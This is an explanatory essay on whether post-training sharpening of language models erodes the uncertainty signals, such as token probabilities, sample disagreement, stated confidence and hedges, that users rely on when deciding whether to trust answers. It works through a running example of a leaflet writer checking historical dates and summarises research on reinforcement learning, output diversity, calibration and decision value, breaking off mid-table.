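# Whether people who defer to sharpened language models lose usable information about uncertainty

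## How answers are trained, sampled and trusted

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge collection of text to produce new text by predicting what comes next. People who ask these models factual questions can check the answers or defer to the model, which here means accepting its answers without checking. Before releasing a model, its developer trains it further, a stage called post-training. This can concentrate the model's probability on fewer of the answers it could already give, which is called sharpening. It is an open question whether sharpening weakens the signs that help a person or a program tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, and if so, whether this leads to worse decisions.

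A woman writing a leaflet on the history of her town asks a chatbot what year the old railway bridge opened, and it replies that the bridge opened in 1887. She can print that or spend an afternoon checking it in the county archive. The reply doesn't help her choose, because it is a plain statement, an answer with no phrase that signals doubt or certainty. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a guide for engineers, begins with a similar scene, in which an engineer pastes a short function into ChatGPT, gets a fluent explanation, and has to decide how far to trust it.

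### One answer out of many

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might give. Many of those answers differ only in wording. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the example of "Paris," "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings with one meaning. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the distribution over meanings.

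Suppose the model gives the bridge's date as 1887 with 55% probability, 1878 with 25%, and 1889 and 1897 with 10% each. The leaflet writer sees only one sampled answer. There is a 45% chance that it gives a year other than 1887, quite possibly in an equally plain sentence.

Temperature is a setting that changes how tokens are sampled without changing the model. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 (treating the year as a single token), 1887 rises from 55% to 79%, 1878 falls from 25% to 16%, and the other two years drop below 3% each. The chance that two separate draws name different years falls from about 62% to 35%. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Ten repeats would then all give 1887, and she could learn nothing about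 the bridge from their agreement.

Any measurement of how much a model's answers vary depends on the sampling temperature. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) used the temperatures that the models' developers recommend, which were 1.0 for one of the three models and 0.6 for the other two.

Reasoning models sample a long chain of thought before they sample an answer. Once a chain has led to 1887, the token "1887" may get a probability close to one, even if another chain would have led to 1878. The uncertainty then lies in which chain is sampled, and the probabilities of the final few tokens may not reflect it.

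### From base model to assistant

Post-training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual post-training methods as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns by predicting text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good responses, often ones people wrote for the purpose. The model learns the format, style and content of those responses. If the writers answered plainly, the model learns to do the same.

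Preference training changes the goal. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes it as aligning the model's output distribution with behavior that appeals to people or meets a task's criteria. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on a fixed set of answer pairs, without a reward model or newly generated answers. Each pair contains a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while limiting how far the model drifts from a reference copy.

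The answers people prefer overlap only partly with the true ones. Türkoğlu recounts the results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the base model GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more reliable on summaries and on questions about a supplied text, but it still added information absent from the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

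Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a check that a program can run, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right. *WildTrace* describes a common version called GRPO, in which the model produces a group of responses to one question and the algorithm credits each response according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first, using rules that checked accuracy and format. Türkoğlu reports that the model's single-answer accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

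When RLVR uses a rule that checks only accuracy and format, a lucky guess earns as much reward as a worked-out answer, and an admission of ignorance earns no more than a wrong number. But a model whose accuracy has risen fivefold also has less to be uncertain about, and a narrower spread of answers may simply reflect that. Del and colleagues add that developers have applied RLVR mainly to mathematics. The leaflet writer's question about when a bridge opened is very different from those problems.

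### Who can see the doubt

Someone could tell that an answer is shaky from four signals: the probabilities of its tokens, disagreement between repeated answers, a confidence figure, and wording that expresses doubt. These signals differ a good deal in who can see them.

Token probabilities are the most direct signal of a model's uncertainty. Developers receive them as log probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* defines a log probability as the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. A probability of 100% becomes 0, 55% becomes −0.60, and 10% becomes −2.30. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, says a developer can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In the bridge example, the developer would see 1878 and its 25% probability without requesting a second answer.

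The newer commercial models have largely stopped giving developers log probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the settings for temperature and log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that guide, cannot run without reasoning. Developers on Google's forum report that its newer models have also stopped returning log probabilities. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* quotes an error message that Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro had begun to return, and *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that the two models in its title return no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Developers can reach Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's, but the interface ignores requests for log probabilities, according to *OpenAI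 SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of Anthropic's page on that arrangement. Anyone who runs a model with public weights on their own machines can still read every probability. They can also study the model's internal activations, from which researchers have trained small classifiers to predict errors.

Sample disagreement is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when someone asks the same question several times. A simple measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. If seven out of ten answers are 1887, the share is 0.7. Anyone can measure this without access to the model's internals, but some interfaces make it easier to collect repeated answers. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers to one request, and OpenAI bills for all of them. Google has dropped the equivalent setting in Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface accepts only requests for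 a single answer, so developers using either must send the question repeatedly.

Users are also losing control over temperature. Google's interface ignores the setting from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, and Anthropic's returns an error for any value below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. Repeated sampling uses many tokens with reasoning models, because each new answer brings a new chain of thought. Türkoğlu cites an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem for DeepSeek-R1 on a set of competition mathematics, so ten answers to one such problem would take about 88,000. The leaflet writer could sample a few answers by opening new chats, but she would have to think of doing so.

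Stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a number the model gives for how likely its answer is to be right. Anyone can get this number simply by asking, but it may be unreliable because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text. Lin and colleagues warn that it can match accuracy on average across many questions without reflecting the model's internal state on any particular one.

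Hedges are phrases that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". Of the four signals, only hedges reach ordinary chat users without the user asking. A user normally sees one answer and its wording. Software built on the model may have access to more, depending on whose model it is.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal can be good or bad in two ways, and much of the confusion about sharpening comes from running them together.

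Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. An error of zero is a perfect score. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method scores best.

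Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC measures it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size.

Suppose the leaflet writer asks ten questions, and six of the answers are right. Here are three confidence signals she might get with them.

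| Signal | On the six right answers | On the four wrong answers | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Signal A is badly calibrated. The answers at 80% are all wrong, which adds 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 to the calibration error, and the answers at 95% add 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. But A ranks the answers perfectly, with the right answer scoring higher in all 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. If she learned that this model's 80% answers tend to be wrong, she could check exactly the four that need it. Signal B has no calibration error but is useless for picking out the errors. Signal C has the same calibration error as A, to two decimal places, but relabeling its numbers can't help her find the errors, because the right and wrong answers carry the same number.

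A report that a model has become overconfident therefore cannot distinguish A from C if it relies only on calibration error. Del and colleagues chose AUROC for their comparisons because confidence signals may rank answers well even when their scale is off. Real signals fall between the extremes. Averaged over their three models, confidence stated once alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.57 on law questions and 0.79 on engineering questions.

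Good ranking helps less, though, when there are no other answers to compare. A company with thousands of scored answers can work out how often A is right when it gives 80% confidence, and correct for the difference. Someone with a single question about a bridge has nothing to rank the answer against, and is likely to take the number at face value. A's bad calibration harms her even though its confidence numbers contain all the information.

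### The argument to be tested

The worry about people who defer to sharpened models comes down to an argument with four premises.

1. Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers.
2. This removes information about which answers are likely to be wrong, instead of only rescaling it. In the terms of the table, it leaves people with something like signal C and not signal A.
3. People and automated systems use that information when they decide what to accept and what to check. The leaflet writer never saw the distribution over years, so a change in it can affect her only through something she does see, such as a hedge or a stated number.
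4. They cannot recover the information in another way, for instance by asking again, asking for a number, consulting a second model, or looking the answer up at a price they would be willing to pay.

If all four hold, their decisions would get worse. They would accept more wrong answers, or waste more effort checking right ones, than they would with the same answers and the old signals. How bad that is depends on how much harm a mistake does and how much effort a check takes. This comparison holds the answers fixed, but post-training often makes them more accurate, so someone who has lost every sign of doubt may still end up with fewer errors in her leaflet.

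## What sharpening is and where in training it happens

The first premise of the argument is that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. The simplest formula for such a change raises every answer's probability to the same power and rescales the results to sum to one:

q(y) ∝ p(y)^g, with g greater than 1

Here p(y) is the probability of an answer y before sharpening, q(y) is its probability afterwards, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A larger g gives a sharper result. For the four possible dates of the railway bridge, it works out like this:

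| Year | Before (g = 1) | g = 2 | g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 55% | 79% | 96% |
| 1878 | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| 1889 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1897 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

Sharpening increases the ratio between two answers' probabilities but never changes which answer is more likely. In the bridge example, 1887 goes from about twice as likely as 1878 to 23 times as likely. The model's chance of being right therefore rises from 55% to 96% if the bridge opened in 1887, but falls from 25% to 4% if it opened in 1878.

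### From self-improvement to reward training

The term comes from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), who asked why language models sometimes get better when they train on their own outputs with no outside feedback. Such training can't add information that the model lacks, so they proposed that it makes existing information easier to reach. Computing the probability a model gives to a particular answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. They defined sharpening as any process that tilts a model towards answers with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. The simplest such score is the log probability of the whole answer. With this score, a fully sharpened model gives nearly all its probability to the single answer that was most probable before.

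Sharpening helps only if probable answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question, kept the most probable one, and often got better accuracy than by picking the most probable token at each step. On mathematics problems, one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, assigned noticeably higher probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) concludes that methods that sample directly from the sharpened distribution, without training, help only when the base model is already reasonably good at the task.

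Post-training usually has an outside reward, so it is less obvious that it sharpens anything. Many methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the model as it was before that stage. The penalty is a constant b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This problem has an exact solution:

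q(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/b)

Here p_ref is the reference model's distribution and r(y) is the reward for answer y. Now suppose that the reward is the reference model's own log probability for the answer. Then exp(r(y)/b) equals p_ref(y)^(1/b), and the solution becomes

q(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + 1/b)

That is sharpening with g = 1 + 1/b. When b is 1, training squares the probabilities, and when b is 0.5, it cubes them. If the reward is instead an increasing linear function of the log probability, the result is still a power of the original distribution, with an exponent that depends on the slope.

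A reward that checks answers against the truth has a different effect. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the solution multiplies the odds of being right by exp(1/b), which is 7.4 when b is 0.5. If the bridge opened in 1878, the probability of 1878 would rise from 25% to 71% and overtake 1887. Raising the original distribution to a power could not do that, because the change depends on new information from the reward. In practice the two effects overlap. Where right answers were already the more probable ones, rewarding correctness and sharpening both make them more probable, and we can't tell the two apart by a rise in accuracy alone.

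### Temperature, new answers and tone

For a single token, sharpening with exponent g is the same as sampling at temperature 1/g. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that this is not true for longer answers. Temperature acts on each token separately, while the formula above acts on whole answers. Suppose a reply begins with "In" 40% of the time, always followed by the same words, and with "The" 60% of the time, followed by any of six equally likely continuations. The reply that begins with "In" is the most probable, at 40%, against 10% for each of the others. Sharpening whole replies with g = 2 raises the share that begin with "In" to 73%. Sampling at temperature 0.5 lowers it to 31%, because the choice of first token depends only on the 40% and 60% probabilities. A user with access to the temperature setting can also turn it back up, but that does not undo training.

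Sharpening can't produce an answer that the original model gave zero probability, since zero to any positive power is zero. This rules out very little, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability. So researchers ask whether the original model could produce the answer within a realistic number of samples, which is the subject of a long dispute about reinforcement learning.

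Sounding certain is also different from sharpening. Fine-tuning on unhedged statements could remove every "I think" from the chatbot's replies while it still answered 1887 only 55% of the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The usual measure in the dispute is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at a large k shows what share of problems the model can solve at all.

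In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt (k = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

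A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 out of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. These results suggest that training had mostly made good solutions more frequent. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, in which it learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, scored well above its base at every k.

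To test whether a higher temperature would reverse the loss, they also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as spread out as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so the training had done more than reduce randomness.

This evidence covers a particular way of training, and later work has shown that changing the training can change the outcome. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, changed how much weight training gives to hard questions. They trained two Qwen3 base models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. At large k, their method beat both the base model and the standard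 GRPO method in seven of the eight comparisons. Rewarding right answers therefore does not necessarily cause the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

Sharpening is still common among released models. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models, including Google's Gemma 4 family, on three benchmarks where a model must use tools over several steps. These tasks are harder for base models, which have seen little text of that kind. The base models were given a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the largest Gemma 4 base model completed over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for its post-trained version. The largest base model caught up with its post-trained version in about three attempts, while the smallest had still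 not caught up after 128.

The "tax" in the title summarizes such curves in one number. For each model, the researchers average the gap between pass@K and pass@k over every k below K, then divide by the model's failure rate on a single attempt to get a score. The tax is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of 42 cases. But a positive tax doesn't necessarily mean that the post-trained model solves fewer problems. If both models ended at 90% and the post-trained one reached that level by its second attempt, the tax would still be positive, because further attempts would solve no more problems. The comparison also covers all of post-training at once, since the developers have not fully disclosed their recipes. The post-trained models ran with their thinking mode off.

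### Questions always or never answered correctly

For someone deciding whether to trust an answer, the more important finding is how success rates change on individual questions. Oh and colleagues sorted the WebShop tasks by how the largest Gemma model did over 128 attempts:

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
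| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model reliable on a quarter of the tasks and unable to solve many others. Yue and colleagues had seen the same pattern on Minerva, where fewer problems had a success rate of 10% or 20% after training and more had a rate of zero. Tajwar and colleagues compared training methods and found that GRPO drives success rates towards 0% and 100%, while their own method keeps them spread out.

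GRPO's reward scaling may be part of the reason. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards within the group of sampled answers. On average, this multiplies the value of a small improvement on a question by 1/√(p(1−p)), where p is the current success rate. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%, so GRPO still gives heavy weight to questions that the model almost always gets right. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to sharpening when the training set has many easy questions. It can't be the whole cause, though, because RLOO, which weights all questions equally, also drove success rates to the extremes.

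*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) compares two training goals, assuming training reaches its exact optimum. The ordinary goal rewards success on a single attempt, and the other rewards at least one success in k attempts. With b = 0.5 and k = 4, the ordinary goal raises the success rate on a question from 90% to 98.5%, while the other raises it only to 90.1%. For a question that starts at 5%, the ordinary goal raises the rate to 28% and the other raises it to 34%. Rewarding success over several attempts therefore shifts the improvement from easy questions to hard ones, and the choice of k controls how much the model sharpens.

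In these solutions no success rate ever falls, so when real training drives the success rate on a question to zero, the cause must lie outside the formula. One likely cause is the small number of samples. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, GRPO has no difference between them to learn from. Training on other questions still changes the same network, and may strengthen a wrong answer to this one.

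A model that never gets the bridge's date right might say 1887 every time or name a different year on each attempt. Its success rate is zero in both cases, but asking again could alert the leaflet writer to trouble only in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring how much the answers differ, whether or not they are right.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this variety through the stages of training. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released the training data and a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after each stage. The study covered 13 of these checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks that ranged from mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested opinions. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers and removed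 any chain of thought to compare only the final answers. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and their main measure of semantic diversity was the average distance between these lists.

The checkpoints belong to three lines trained from one base model. The Think line is trained to reason before it answers. It went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Instruct line answers directly and went through the same three stages with data from a wider range of sources. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

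| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. The Instruct line lost much of its diversity during DPO. Both lines used the same sequence of methods, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. When two teacher models produce similar answers, a model trained to imitate them learns to produce similar answers too.

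The two lines in the table are not fully separate. Supervised fine-tuning for Instruct started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%, so the −38 in the table is a partial recovery. This strengthens the case that the data matters, since the same method removed diversity with one dataset and restored some of it with another. But it also means that nobody has measured the effect of fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data.

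The RL-Zero figure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models also changed much less than the others. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, close to the base model's 56%, while Think reached 93% and Instruct 80%. A model that has hardly improved is unlikely to have narrowed its answers much. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K alone, so it can narrow answers a great deal on the kind of problem it rewards.

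Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, support the explanation from data with a different kind of evidence. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models for stories and measured how much the settings, genres and characters varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, variety fell as the model fitted the fine-tuning data more closely, and it fell further as they added examples. When they changed the training so that fine-tuning didn't affect the model's choice of subject, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered about 85% of the lost variety. Stories have no right answer, however, so these results can't show how fine-tuning affects a model's uncertainty about facts.

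### Fewer wrong answers or fewer kinds of answer

A drop in diversity is an improvement if the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from genuine narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured diversity among all 16 answers and then among only the right ones. They counted the loss as genuine narrowing if the right answers became as uniform as the whole set, and as the removal of wrong answers if the right ones stayed as varied as before.

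The split depended heavily on the task. Narrowing among right answers made up 83% of the loss on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on the programming test HumanEval. The mathematics figure is less worrying than it sounds for someone checking facts, because all the right answers to a mathematics problem end in the same result, so the narrowing is in how the model explains its solution.

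Their method misses a change that the leaflet writer needs it to detect. Suppose a base model gives five different wrong years for the bridge, and after training it gives the same wrong year every time. Overall diversity falls, and there are no right answers to compare, so the method would count this as the removal of wrong answers, although the model has become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

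On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, semantic diversity fell by 79% in the Think line. Accuracy also fell, from 10.0% to 8.6%, under scoring so strict that no checkpoint exceeded 12.2%, so the removal of wrong answers can't explain the loss of diversity. But a second measure, which uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies or contradicts another, hardly moved, going from 0.97 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 means that the answers all imply each other and 1 that they are unrelated. The answers became much more alike in content and style but still did not make the same claims. The main measure can also miss disagreement over details, since it scores two sentences as very similar when they differ only in whether the year is 1887 or 1878. A 62% loss of semantic diversity therefore doesn't mean a 62% loss of sample disagreement, and the effect on warnings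 based on disagreement needs separate evidence.

The choice of temperature adds some uncertainty. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. On the base model, they found that the lower temperature reduced semantic diversity by only 11%. They did not repeat the check on the post-trained models, where it could matter more because a low temperature can exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose that training changed the probabilities of the bridge dates from 55, 25, 10 and 10% to 80, 10, 5 and 5%. At a temperature of 1, the chance that two answers disagree would fall from 62% to 35%, a loss of 44%. At 0.6, it would fall from 44% to 9%, a loss of 79%.

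They also tested whether the narrowness came from reasoning before answering. They made the Think models skip their chain of thought and concluded that this restored no diversity, so the loss must be in the model's weights. Their figures support this on most tasks but not on summaries of Reddit posts, where diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Those summaries also got much worse, so some of the regained variety was probably error.

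The first premise holds for most of the models in these studies, but the name of a training method does not reliably indicate how much it sharpened a model. Supervised fine-tuning on narrow data sharpened Olmo 3 more than reinforcement learning did, and reinforcement learning can reduce a model's coverage or leave it intact, depending on how it weights hard questions. When a commercial chatbot's training recipe is unpublished, the only way to know how sharpened the model is is to measure it.

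## What makes uncertainty information usable, and when sharpening destroys it

A sharpened model puts more of its probability on fewer answers, but this doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. The second premise of the argument is that sharpening removes information about which answers are likely to be wrong, rather than only rescaling it. Information is usable if it helps a particular person or program make better decisions, so we can test the premise by assigning values to the outcomes of those decisions.

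### Accept or check

Suppose the leaflet writer has a long list of dates from the chatbot. She can check any date in the archive, which always gives the right answer, and printing a wrong date is 10 times as bad for her as having to check one. If a date has probability p of being right, accepting it unchecked is on average 10 × (1 − p) times as bad as checking it. That number is below 1 only when p is above 90%, so she should accept the dates that are more than 90% likely to be right and check the rest.

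Half of the chatbot's answers are 95% reliable and half are 65% reliable, so 80% are right overall. Her average loss per answer depends on the signal that comes with each one.

| What she sees | What she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or 65%, both accurate | Accepts the 95% answers, checks the others | 0.75 |
| 99% or 93%, taken at face value | Accepts everything | 2.0 |
| 99% or 93%, once she knows what they mean | Accepts the 99% answers, checks the others | 0.75 |
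| The same signal every time, with the average accuracy known | Checks everything | 1.0 |

With the accurate signal, her expected loss is 0.5 for each answer she accepts and 1 for each she checks, an average of 0.75 per answer. The overstated signal puts every answer above her cutoff, so she checks none of them and one in five of the dates she prints is wrong. Once she learns that answers marked 93% are right only 65% of the time, she does as well as with the accurate signal. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that participants with feedback learned to make this kind of correction to an overconfident AI's scores within 50 trials. But if every answer comes with the same signal, she can't use it to tell which answers are less reliable. Their overall accuracy of 80% is below her cutoff, so the best she can do is check everything.

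Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, split the loss from imperfect probabilities into two parts that match these cases. One part comes from miscalibration. The user can remove it by correcting the numbers or, if higher numbers still mean higher accuracy, by moving the cutoff. Here she could accept only answers above 96%. The other part comes from giving the same number to answers that differ in reliability, and correcting the numbers cannot remove it. In the example, this second part is 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25.

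Their formula also shows that miscalibration adds no loss unless it changes a decision. The 99% answers are only 95% reliable, but she would accept them either way. The 93% answers are 65% reliable, and accepting one has an expected loss 10 × (0.90 − 0.65) = 2.5 higher than checking it. Since these are half of the answers, the average loss rises by 1.25, from 0.75 to 2.0.

The last row of the table assumes she knows the average accuracy. Someone who doesn't know it might take plain statements as certainties, accept them all and lose 2.0. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* suggests that telling people a system's overall accuracy can stop them from attributing too much confidence to it. That could reduce the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, but reducing it to 0.75 requires a signal that differs between answers.

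### What a signal is worth, and to whom

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal as the best average payoff someone could get with it minus the best they could get without it. For the leaflet writer, an ideal user would gain 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25 per answer from either the accurate signal or the overstated one. But if the writer takes the overstated signal at face value, she does worse than if she had ignored it.

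The signal's value also depends on how much a check costs. The signal is useless to her if a check costs less than 0.5, because she should then check every date, or more than 3.5, because she should then accept every date. Between those costs, its value peaks at 0.75 per answer when a check costs 2. The same change to a model could therefore matter a great deal to one user and not at all to another.

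The usefulness of uncertainty information also depends on what the user already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures an AI's value by what it adds to the person's own information. If the leaflet writer knows that the railway reached her town in 1885, she can rule out 1878 as the bridge's opening date, so a warning that the model was uncertain between 1878 and 1887 would tell her little. Similarly, a model can become more accurate without helping a user if it has improved only on questions she could already answer.

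Guo and colleagues tested this idea on 421 people who estimated house prices, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The two AI models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One of them used two house features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them, which gave it more to add to people's own estimates. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, and the other model reduced them by 6.0. When people also saw explanations that highlighted where the model could add to their own judgment, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment on spotting deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the information value available for the task, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions contained only about 30%. People can leave much of the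 information in a signal unused, so losing it may hurt real users less than ideal ones.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The framework covers people who choose between their own answer and the AI's, but the same distinction applies to people who decide which of the AI's answers to check. If the leaflet writer accepts every answer, she loses 2.0 because she accepts too many. If she accepts a random half, she accepts the right number but still loses 1.5, twice as much as if she had accepted the reliable half. The same would happen to a user who kept checking as often as before after the signal had stopped distinguishing between answers.

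### Ten answers from a sharpened model

The power formula from the previous section simplifies post-training, but *Reasoning with Sampling* gives some reason to use it. It found that sampling from a base model's sharpened distribution gave about the same single-attempt accuracy on reasoning tasks as a leading reinforcement learning method. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried powers from 1 to 16, and a power of 4 is in the middle of that range.

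Suppose two questions from the leaflet writer's list each have only two possible answers. The model gives its top answer 70% for the year the mill closed and 90% for the year the school opened, and these figures match its accuracy. Sharpening with a power of 4 raises the 70% to 96.7% and the 90% to 99.98%. Someone who sees the exact probabilities and knows the power has lost nothing, because taking the fourth root of each probability and rescaling gives back the original 70% and 90%. Even without knowing the power, they could still rank the two answers correctly, because the school's date still has the higher probability.

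Many users can't see the probabilities, though, and have to sample answers instead. Suppose that the leaflet writer asks each question ten times.

| | Mill | School |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer's probability before sharpening | 70% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten answers agree | 3% | 35% |
| Top answer's probability after sharpening | 96.7% | 99.98% |
| Chance that all ten answers agree | 72% | nearly 100% |

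Before sharpening, she sees more agreement on the school than on the mill 81% of the time, equal agreement 12% of the time, and more agreement on the mill 7% of the time. After sharpening, she sees equal agreement 72% of the time, nearly always because all twenty answers to each question agree. In those cases, she would treat an answer that is 70% reliable exactly like one that is 90% reliable.

More samples would help, but sharpening raises the number she needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement about the mill, she needs 9 answers before sharpening and 91 afterwards. For the school, the number rises from 29 to about 20,000. The information is still in the model's probabilities, but someone who can draw only ten samples can no longer use it.

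Ten answers to a question with two options can show only six levels of agreement, from an even split to unanimity. Sharpening pushes most questions into the top level. A similar loss occurs in image classification when engineers correct a model's confidence by sorting it into a few bins. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that this method, which can leave only about ten different confidence values, lowered AUROC. Answers in the same bin have the same score, so any ranking among them is effectively random.

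### When sharpening changes the order

With only two possible answers per question, raising every probability to the same power never changes which question has the more probable top answer. With more answers it can. Suppose that the model's probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10% for the date of the chapel, and 40% and four times 15% for the date of the theatre. Squaring and rescaling them gives this:

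| | Top probability before | Top probability after squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Chapel | 45% | 49% |
| Theatre | 40% | 64% |

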